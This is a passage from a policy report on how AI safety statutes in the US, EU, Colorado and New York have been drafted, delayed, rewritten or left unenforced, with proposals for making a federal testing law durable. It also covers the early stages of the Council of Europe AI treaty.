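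| CAISI codification | Low funding; cap on expert staff | Not part of the bargain | Unanimous in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Stronger laws stay | Obernolte not formally on it |
| MONITOR Act | No direct government testing | Stronger laws stay | Democratic sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Most measures start after 18 months | Stronger laws stay | Two Democrats and one Republican |
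| Anthropic's draft | High bar for blocking a model | Overrides some laws | Criticism from safety advocates |

In this small sample, duties on developers won wider Republican support when they came with limits on the states. Codifying an office won the widest support because it imposed no duties on companies. This is only a loose comparison, because the sponsors of the December bills have had little time to recruit Republicans. They also wrote the bills after Democrats had won control of the next Congress, when they had less reason to make concessions early.

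All three December bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies last significantly longer if Congress shields them from presidential control, for example by giving their leaders fixed terms. Because the president can dismiss the commerce secretary, the new regulator would have little of this protection, even though a statute would create it.

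### Should Congress write voluntary testing into law?

Federal testing of frontier models rests mostly on voluntary agreements and an executive order. In December 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The next president could end or ignore all these measures in January 2029.

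Supporters of codification argue that Congress should write CAISI and its testing into law while both parties support them. If a statute required CAISI to exist and to offer tests, the president could not close it by executive order. CAISI could also plan several years ahead and recruit staff who might not join an office with an uncertain future. Its supporters could seek such a law without first winning a fight over stricter rules. The unanimous committee vote suggests that it could pass.

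The statute would offer fairly modest protection, however. It would secure the office better than the testing, because companies could still refuse to take part.

Opponents reply that a weak statute may block a stronger one. Preemption would do this most directly, by stopping states from filling gaps that Congress left. A sunset clause only limits this risk, because Congress could extend the three years in a spending bill. A weak law could also reduce the pressure to act, by letting members of Congress say they have dealt with AI safety. Once in force, it would be hard to strengthen as well as to repeal, because either change would face the 60-vote hurdle.

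This reply has some historical support. Congress passed a fairly weak food and drug law in 1906 and did not replace it with a much stronger one until 1938, after an untested medicine had killed more than 100 people. The first law did not prevent the second, and it left the government with officials and experience to build on. But 32 years would be a very long time to wait for a stronger AI law. Mayhew and Yan write that a congressional enactment "can be just a first draft", which is reassuring only if Congress revises it soon enough.

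Republicans and Democrats both want to codify CAISI, so sponsors of tougher rules can include it in a larger package to attract votes, as Obernolte and Trahan did in their June draft. Codifying CAISI alone would give up that leverage, but holding it back would leave the office without statutory protection until the larger package passed.

Codifying CAISI seems worthwhile if the bill does not restrict the states. An office established by statute, with staff and testing experience, would make a later mandatory law easier to carry out, and a short bill about CAISI would hardly end Congress's interest in AI. The case is much weaker if the bill also broadly preempts state law, because it would replace state duties that already bind companies with federal tests that companies can decline.

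### The bills after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January 2027. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3 will lapse, including those that committees approved over the summer. Sponsors would have to introduce these bills again.

The new majority will choose the committee chairs and decide what reaches the floor, so the early stages should become much easier for bills like Trahan's and Schiff's. The later stages will change less, because defeating a filibuster would still take 60 votes and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto would require many Republican votes in both chambers.

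Some Republicans may support an AI safety statute. In an article for a Transformer series on the 2028 election, Representative Nathaniel Moran urged the party to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. A sponsor could also attach AI provisions to the annual defense authorization act, which a president is less likely to veto over one section. This approach would suit rules on testing for national security risks better than a full licensing system, which would probably draw enough opposition to threaten the whole bill.

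Timing is a particular problem for the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Trump signed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. An administration that opposed the law could then ask Congress to repeal duties that nobody had yet enforced.

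## How AI statutes have been delayed, rewritten and overridden

The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait looks risky because other AI laws have already been delayed, rewritten or overridden. Research on Congress suggests that major statutes rarely disappear. AI statutes are too new for that kind of research, but we can already compare what four legislatures passed with what companies now have to do.

| Law | Became law | Duties first due | What changed afterwards | Who changed it | How long the change took |
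| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | In stages, February 2025 to August 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems start 12 to 16 months later | European Parliament and member governments, on the Commission's proposal | Eight months |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | February 2026 | Start moved to June 2026; then a narrower law, due January 2027, replaced it | Legislature and governor | Two years from signing to replacement |
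| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | California's wording replaced much of the text | Legislature and governor | Three months |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Took effect on schedule | Nobody | None |

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force on August 1, 2024. Its most extensive duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The Act gave companies two years to prepare for the first group and three for the second.

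The European Commission proposed changing this timetable in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a bill dated November 19, 2025. Parliament and the member governments agreed on a text in May 2026 and adopted it in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to take effect. It went through the same legislative procedure as the Act in about a fifth of the time.

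The table compares the original dates with those in the European Union's final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Original start | Start now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on certain uses, such as manipulative systems | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
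| Enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Same duties for models released before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | December 2, 2026 |

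The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, therefore took effect on schedule. The EU also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces those duties. The office now supervises most AI systems that a corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect those companies' premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

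The official reason for the delay was that neither the technical standards that tell companies how to comply nor the national authorities meant to supervise them were ready. The member governments that voted for the delay had helped to make it necessary. They were due to appoint those authorities by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that a year later only a few had told the Commission whom to contact.

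Part of the delay's effect is permanent. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new units of it. A hiring tool launched in October 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable. Now a private employer can use it for years without those duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

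The Omnibus also weakened one duty already in force. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that staff who work with AI have a "sufficient level" of understanding of it. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level.

### Colorado's replacement

Colorado's law of May 2024 was the first broad state law on AI. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

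Colorado legislators could not agree on a revision to the state's AI law in their regular 2025 session. In a special session later that year, they agreed only to delay its start date to June 30, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Postponing a statute is often the easiest way to change it, because people who want to strengthen it and people who want to scrap it can both vote for more time.

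In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law before it took effect. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to correct for unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

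Polis signed a replacement twenty days later, so the original duties never bound any company. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains.

Despite its timing, the lawsuit probably only added pressure to a deal that was already close. Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the original law, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new law as the product of several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and business.

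The suit may matter more for the replacement law, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. A court order pausing enforcement covers both laws, according to LawFuel. The pause lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI can file up to 28 days after the state finalizes its detailed rules. So the new duties could take effect in January before Colorado's attorney general, the only official who can enforce them, is allowed to do so.

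### What California and New York gave up before signing

California and New York did more of their bargaining before their laws were final. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required frontier developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut down their models. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026.

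Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls SB 53 a "light-touch" law that requires safety protocols of a kind every frontier developer already publishes. That is probably part of the reason it took effect on time. It also limits what the law adds to existing practice, although a developer that wants to stop publishing its protocols now has a legal reason to continue.

New York's legislature passed the stricter RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that technology companies had also pressed for a weaker law. New York governors often agree to sign a bill only if legislators promise to amend it immediately afterwards. Hochul signed the RAISE Act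 in December 2025 after a compromise, and signed the promised amendments on March 27, 2026.

The final law does not require third-party audits or include whistleblower protections, and its fines are lower. It still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The amendments also define large frontier developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They gave the state's financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. That could let New York add detail later without a new statute. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of early December 2026 it does not yet bind any developer.

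A provision bargained away in one state can reappear in another. Illinois legislators included independent audits in their frontier AI bill in 2026 and passed it almost unanimously, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Attacks on state laws from Washington

State AI laws also face opposition from outside the state legislature. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

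The order directs officials to pursue ways of weakening state laws, but it does not and could not repeal any itself. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. An executive order is none of these, so a president generally cannot override state law alone, as Bullock explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025).

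The federal government could try to overturn state AI laws in court. In Executive Order 14365, Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge these laws, and suggested arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar argument that September, but Bullock thinks it would probably fail against the frontier safety laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive this kind of challenge unless they deliberately favor local businesses over outside ones, which the frontier safety laws do not. An older test, from 1970, strikes down laws whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with their local benefits. To strike down New York's law under that test, a judge would have to find that it does little for safety, though a large majority of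 the state's legislators decided otherwise.

In Colorado the Justice Department relied on equal protection instead. That argument would be hard to use against SB 53, because a duty to publish a safety framework has nothing to do with race or sex. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that in August 2026 the department backed another xAI lawsuit, against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, but Bullock had pointed out that the order exempts child safety laws only from the proposal it asks officials to draft for Congress, not from lawsuits or funding cuts.

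The order also threatens states' federal funding. Congress created a $42.45 billion program in 2021 to extend fast internet access, and states had planned to spend an estimated $21 billion or more of it on things other than building networks. Trump told the Commerce Department to deny this part of the money, as far as the law allows, to states with "onerous" AI laws. Bullock thought this threat was the part of the order most likely to influence states. It should work best on small rural states that need the money and worst on California and New York, which can afford to lose it. In June 2026 the Associated Press found no sign that the White House had withheld any money. States had introduced more AI bills than the year before, some of them from Republicans.

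The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, 90 days to explain when its own statute overrides state AI laws. The FTC published a proposal on July 1, nearly four months late (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The proposal cites Colorado's law, which the state had repealed seven weeks earlier, as an example of one that is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules (FTC, 2026). The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left alone. EFF seems to have the better argument, because a policy statement only tells the public how an agency reads a statute, and Congress did not write the FTC's statute with AI in mind. The order also asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models. A binding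 regulation would threaten SB 53 more seriously than a policy statement, but the commission would first have to show that Congress had given it power over AI developers.

Congress can override state laws much more securely by passing a statute that says so. In 2025 members tried to put a moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, but it was removed before the bill passed. The House draft of June 2026 included a narrower, three-year version. A federal statute of this kind could make the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois unenforceable at once, however popular they are in those states. An overridden state law normally stays on the books without effect, so the state could enforce it again if the federal provision expired.

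### Between passage and first enforcement

AI statutes have been most vulnerable to delay and revision before enforcement begins. SB 53 took effect 94 days after Newsom signed it, and the EU gave developers of general-purpose models one year. Both sets of duties started on time. Colorado allowed more than 20 months, and the EU allowed two to three years for high-risk systems, but those duties did not start on schedule. The EU weakened its staff-training duty almost 18 months after it began to apply, but the week before enforcement was due to start.

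A law is vulnerable during this period for several reasons. Opponents can point to high predicted costs, while supporters have no results to show yet. Companies have spent little on complying, so they would lose little investment if the law disappeared. Officials still have to write standards and hire staff, and every missed deadline becomes an argument for postponement. A company can also sue before it has to change anything, as xAI did. Different officials may also be in charge by the time the duties start. After the November 2026 elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to reassess their exposure in states with new attorneys general.

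But a long wait may partly reflect how broad and expensive a law's duties are. Legislators allow more time for such duties, which would attract opposition anyway. SB 53 might have survived a two-year wait because it requires so little. Four laws are too few to separate the effect of the wait from that of the duties, though both probably matter.

Research on Congress and federal agencies links many repeals and closures to a change of party control. The changes to these AI laws did not require one. Polis signed Colorado's law "with reservations" and later signed its replacement, and Hochul signed both versions of New York's. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed delaying it. Veto players protect a law only while at least one of them wants to keep it as it is, and in these cases the people who had approved the law came to want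 changes.

A legislature can shorten the exposed period by making the simplest duties take effect immediately. Incident reporting, for example, needs little more than a form and an office to receive it. If a duty depends on a technical standard, the statute could let developers follow their own documented method until the official standard is ready, so that a late standard would not delay the duty.

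### Was this ordinary correction?

Defenders of these changes can argue that first attempts at regulating a new technology contain mistakes, and that legislatures were doing their job by fixing them before companies spent money on complying. Without the delay, the EU would have enforced detailed duties before the standards that explain how to meet them were ready. The same amendment added a ban and gave the EU's regulator more power, and the Future of Privacy Forum concluded that the Act's core obligations were untouched. New York's changes let developers follow largely the same rules in two states.

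There is a good case for the EU's amendment. It largely keeps the duties on high-risk systems and sets fixed new dates for them, and the reason for the delay was real, even if governments were partly to blame for it. Its drawbacks are the extra months without protection and the exemption for systems launched in the meantime.

The defense works less well for Colorado. A correction would have been a cheaper or clearer way to prevent discrimination by AI systems. The replacement instead removes the general duty to prevent it and relies mainly on telling people when a system has influenced a decision about them. The legislature was entitled to change its policy, but anyone who had expected the 2024 law to last would have been wrong within two years.

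New York's case is somewhere in between. Hochul had a fair point that the original bill was not specific enough, and a shared standard is cheaper to follow. But the bill's vagueness did not justify dropping outside audits, which Illinois managed to write into law a few months later.

Delay also matters more for AI than for most technologies, because developers can release several generations of models in the 16 months that the EU added for some high-risk systems. The EU's new dates still depend on standards that other bodies have to finish. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies could make the same case for a second postponement.

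## Keeping a statute working when the executive opposes it

Legislatures in Europe, Colorado and New York had to vote to delay or rewrite their AI laws. A US president who opposes a statute may be able to weaken it without a vote, because most federal statutes work only if federal officials carry them out.

A president can stop a statute from working in five main ways. The law limits all of them, but each limit has a gap.

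| What the executive does | What limits it | The gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declines to enforce the statute | The president's constitutional duty to see that the laws are "faithfully executed" | Courts seldom review a decision not to enforce |
| Withholds money | The Impoundment Control Act of 1974, under which only Congress can cancel money it has appropriated | Private groups may be unable to sue, and the money can expire first |
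| Removes officials | Statutes that allow removal only for misconduct or neglect | The Supreme Court struck down the best-known one in June 2026 |
| Leaves posts empty | The Vacancies Act of 1998, which usually limits acting officials to 210 days | No court can make a president nominate anyone |
| Reinterprets the statute's terms | Judges, who since 2024 no longer defer to an agency's reading | Somebody has to sue, and the agency can use its reading until it loses |

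These gaps mattered in 2025. In August the administration asked Congress to cancel about $4 billion in foreign aid, so late in the budget year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let it withhold the money while a lawsuit continued, because the 1974 act probably bars aid groups from suing. Trump had also fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. That left the board one short of the three members it needs to decide cases, so it could not decide any for most of the year.

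The government's AI testing center, CAISI, has lost influence through similar steps. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days in the job. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page section on testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The center kept testing, but no agency or company has a legal duty to listen to it. Transformer expects that writing the center into law would help protect it from politics, but a law that only required it to exist would not have prevented any of these steps.

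### The TikTok law

Congress passed a law in 2024 to end Chinese control of TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, and Biden signed it on April 24. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, had until January 19, 2025, to sell the American business. Without a sale, app stores and hosting companies would break the law by distributing or updating the app after that date. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was making progress. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline.

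TikTok went offline on January 19, 2025, the law's deadline, and came back that evening. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The TikTok Ban Withers Away*, recounts that its hosting companies restored it after Trump's team reportedly promised that they would face no liability. Trump took office the next day and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, which was not the extension the law allowed. He prolonged the pause on April 4, June 19 and September 16. On September 25, he declared that a planned sale would satisfy the law and barred enforcement for another 120 days (White House, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*). The sale closed on January 22, 2026 (Axios, *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, 2026), 368 days after the deadline.

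The administration also tried to protect companies from later penalties. The Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025) is a set of letters in which Attorney General Pamela Bondi told companies that they had not broken the law. She reasoned that the law should not be read to infringe on the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. The letters to Apple and Google add that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them. The website Lawfare considers such promises legally weak. If they don't hold up, a later administration might still be able to collect civil penalties, since the government generally has five years to seek them.

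A pause like this is very hard to challenge in court. Rozenshtein points to two Supreme Court rulings. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. The TikTok law also gave only the attorney general the power to enforce it.

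Two software engineers sued anyway in March 2026. They own shares in the parent companies of Google and Facebook, which compete with TikTok. The government replied that shareholders cannot sue over harm to a company, and that the engineers had missed a 90-day deadline, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November 2026, almost 22 months after the first pause.

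The law did eventually lead to a sale, which Rozenshtein had thought highly unlikely once ByteDance no longer faced a ban. But whether the sale did what Congress wanted is disputed. ByteDance's stake is below 20 percent, the level at which the law counts an app as foreign-controlled, according to CBS News. The engineers allege that ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm, runs the marketing and has a seat on the board. The law forbids cooperation on the algorithm but lets the president decide whether a sale meets that condition. Trump therefore controlled both when the law applied and what counted as obeying it.

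Apple and Google were more cautious than the hosting companies and kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 13, 24 days after Trump's first order. They risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion in all. A severe penalty can evidently make companies obey a law for a while even if the president has promised not to enforce it. It also gives the president leverage over them, since Trump could have threatened to end the enforcement pause at any time.

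An AI safety law might hold up better than the TikTok law. Trump could treat TikTok as a matter of foreign affairs, where a president's own powers are strongest, but it would be harder to treat a duty on American companies to test their models that way. Enforcing the TikTok law meant taking an app away from 170 million people, whereas enforcing a testing duty would usually just delay a new model. Congress could also let people other than the attorney general enforce an AI law.

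An AI law might do worse than the TikTok law in one way, because anyone could see whether ByteDance had sold TikTok, but a developer can cut its safety tests short without the public noticing. If the government stopped enforcing a testing duty, people outside the company might not know for months what had changed.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and an independent AI regulator

One traditional way to protect a statute from a hostile president is to have it enforced by an independent agency, whose leaders the president could not dismiss over policy. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley once proposed such an agency to license AI developers, but the Supreme Court has now made that design unworkable for almost any regulator.

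In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because keeping her on would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. An agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them. An AI regulator would need at least one of these powers to make a developer do anything.

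The 6–3 ruling leaves some room for independent bodies. On the same day, the Court protected the governors of the Federal Reserve from removal because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls that decision narrow, and an AI agency could hardly claim the same history. More usefully, the Court noted that a body that only investigates and informs Congress might not hold executive power at all. Congress could probably set up an independent office to study frontier models and report on them, as long as the office gave no orders to developers.

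A statute that ignores the ruling could backfire. When the Court has struck down removal protections, it has usually left the rest of the statute in force. If Congress gave an AI commission power to block models and counted on the commission's independence, the president could end up controlling that power, and Congress would struggle to take it back. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) cites Justice Gorsuch's warning that a president would probably veto the attempt.

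The Congressional Research Service suggests other checks, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present or a supermajority vote before an agency acts. These would make it harder for a president to use an AI regulator against a disliked company, but easier to stop the regulator from acting at all, because firing a few commissioners would be enough. A safety statute should apply such requirements only to decisions that weaken the rule, such as exempting a developer.

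Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, proposes moving some regulatory work to private auditors, whom a president cannot fire, under the oversight of a federal agency. But auditors can favor the companies that pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors systematically underreported pollution when factories chose and paid them. Reports became more accurate when auditors were assigned at random, earned fixed fees from a common pool and were better monitored. An AI law could require the same conditions, but someone would have to assign the auditors and manage the pool. If a federal agency did this, the president could still let the system lapse.

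### Are AI laws that need the executive too brittle?

*AI policy must fail gracefully* (2026), published in the magazine Asterisk, argues that a well-designed law should keep some of its effect when an institution behind it fails, just as a well-designed aircraft can land after losing an engine. Much AI policy assumes that the executive branch will supply the expertise, carry out the rules and oversee the results. The article calls laws that depend on this cooperation brittle, because their supporters will not always be in power, and recommends spreading authority among Congress, the states and the courts.

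The essay's main example of brittleness is Biden's 2023 order, but Trump could revoke that order himself, so it is weak evidence about statutes. The TikTok law is better evidence because it went unenforced for a year even though Congress passed it by large majorities and the Supreme Court upheld it.

Asterisk acknowledges that spreading authority can also slow down a future administration with good policies. For AI, this delay could be serious if a dangerous model needed a response within days. It therefore makes sense to let the executive act quickly in an emergency, but to have the ordinary duties apply without waiting for the executive to act.

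### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy is to place the duty directly on companies. If a statute requires developers to test their models, a developer that skips the tests breaks the law whatever the agency does. Its lawyers and insurers will care about the violation, especially if a later administration can still collect the penalty, but some companies will take the risk. The duty also has to be clear enough to follow without official guidance, or companies will have a good argument for postponing compliance.

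Congress can also set a deadline by writing that the agency "shall" issue a rule by a certain date. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, so this wording allows a lawsuit over a missed deadline, which "may" usually does not. The court generally cannot dictate the rule's content, so a hostile agency can still write a weak one.

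A default that takes effect when the agency misses its deadline is stronger. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and banned land disposal of any listed waste that still had no standard by May 1990. The agency issued the last standards that month. Companies that needed to get rid of waste had a strong reason to want the standards finished. Congress can still postpone a default if enough companies complain.

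Lawsuits against developers avoid the main obstacle in the TikTok case, because the court does not have to tell federal prosecutors what to do. However, private parties can sue in federal court only if they have standing, meaning the defendant has caused them a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a violation of a statute does not by itself give someone standing, even if Congress has authorized the suit. Someone whom an AI system has already harmed could probably sue, but a testing law is mostly meant to prevent a catastrophe that threatens everybody, and fear of one is probably not enough for standing. A duty to publish test results might help, since courts have sometimes let people sue when a company or agency withholds information that the law entitles them to.

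State attorneys general are better placed to enforce a statute the executive opposes. Congress already lets them enforce some federal laws, including the one on children's online privacy, and they can also sue in state courts, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. In the TikTok order, the White House called attempted enforcement by states or private parties an encroachment on the executive, but that claim rested partly on the U.S. attorney general's sole authority to enforce the TikTok law. An AI statute could expressly give states a role in enforcement, though most state offices lack staff with the expertise to judge a frontier model.

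Asterisk proposes a federally funded technical network for state enforcers, based at the FTC, and expects it could pass only under a Democratic president with Democrats controlling at least one chamber of Congress. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the FTC looks like a poor place to base it. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) reports that the commission's proposal on overriding state AI laws came out days after the ruling and closely follows the administration's agenda.

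Protected funding keeps an office from depending on a yearly vote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. But an unwilling leader can decline the money, and Congress can still reduce it. In 2025 the bureau's acting head requested nothing for one quarter, and Congress later cut the most the bureau can request by almost half. It is safer to have developers pay for the tests.

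Whistleblower protection helps uncover violations that nobody is looking for. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, would cover employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a serious AI danger, even if no law has been broken. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department first, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A hostile department therefore could not block a complaint by ignoring it, although Asterisk notes that it could rush out a badly reasoned decision just before the deadline. The protection also works only if someone inside the company knows about the problem and is willing to report it.

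Reports to Congress can help legislators notice when a law has stopped working. An agency that opposes the law can submit its reports late or omit useful information, so developers should report to Congress directly. Congress would then need staff who can understand the reports. The Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972, provided that kind of expertise until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Members of the president's party may also prefer not to read the reports.

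### Rewriting "the agency may require testing"

If a statute says that "the agency may require testing", developers have no duty until the agency acts. The agency can do nothing without breaking the law, and nobody can sue. A stronger version might read:

1. From July 1, 2028, a developer shall not release a frontier model until an independent tester has tested it for the dangerous capabilities that this section lists.
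2. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The agency may replace this measure by regulation, but the new one must cover the most capable models on the market.
3. The agency shall publish test methods by January 1, 2028. Until it does, each developer shall publish and follow its own method, and shall wait 60 days after testing before it releases a model.
4. A tester qualifies if the agency or any state has accredited it and it has no other financial tie to the developer.
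5. The developer shall publish a summary of the results, and shall send the full results to the agency, the responsible committees of Congress and any state attorney general who asks for them.
6. A state attorney general may sue a developer that breaks this section, in state or federal court, within eight years.
7. No federal official may waive these duties or give up a claim under this section, except in a settlement that a court approves.

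If the agency did nothing, developers would still have to test their models from July 2028. The law already defines the models and the capabilities, states can accredit testers, and developers pay for the work. The 60-day wait works like the ban on waste disposal, because it gives developers a reason to press the agency for test methods. Under the eight-year limit, a developer could not safely ignore the law just because one president had promised not to enforce it.

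Item 7 is the least certain part. The Justice Department would probably argue that Congress cannot control how the department settles claims, and after *Slaughter* it might win. Even then, Item 6 would still work if the statute makes the states' claims separate from the federal government's. Item 6 might also attract some Republicans, since the bipartisan draft of June 2026 reportedly gave state attorneys general a similar role.

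The clause cannot guarantee good tests. With no agency to set methods, a developer could choose easy methods and a friendly tester, and a state would have to prove in court that the testing was a sham. Until the agency published its methods, the wait would also apply to harmless models, even ones the agency wanted to let through. Sponsors could shorten the wait to win votes, but too short a wait would give developers little reason to want the agency to act.

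## Making and leaving an AI safety treaty

A well-drafted US statute may keep working under a president who opposes it, but it cannot bind a developer that works entirely in China, and it gives other governments no assurance that Congress will keep it. A treaty can address both problems, because each government promises the others that it will keep a rule in force. But treaties usually take years to make, and most let a member leave after a few months' notice.

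### From negotiation to entry into force

The first binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. The treaty is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

| Step | What it does | Date for the AI convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal work starts | Governments begin to discuss a treaty | 2019 |
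| Adoption | Settles the text | May 17, 2024 |
| Opening for signature | Lets governments show that they intend to join | September 5, 2024 |
| First ratification | Makes the European Union's consent final | May 15, 2026 |
| Next known ratification | Does the same for Bosnia and Herzegovina | October 28, 2026 |
| Entry into force | Makes the treaty binding on those that have ratified it | April 2027 at the earliest, if the missing ratifications come in December |

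Formal work on the convention began in 2019, according to Agent Liability's *Council of Europe AI Framework Convention 2024 Operators Guide*, so settling the text took about five years. All the Council's members took part in the drafting, as did the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several Latin American countries, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*. China did not take part. Under the published text (Council of Europe, 2024), a country outside the Council that took no part in the drafting can join only after the convention is in force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite it.

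Signing a treaty of this kind does not yet bind a country to carry it out. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. The Biden administration signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, but the United States has not ratified it.

Ratification is slower than signing because it usually involves a legislature. The EU also signed on the opening day. The European Parliament approved the convention on March 11, 2026, by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CADE's *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention* (2026) describes this approval as part of the EU's internal procedure for joining. The EU ratified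 on May 15 (Council of Europe, 2026), just over 20 months after signing. Bosnia and Herzegovina took less than 11 months from signing to ratification.

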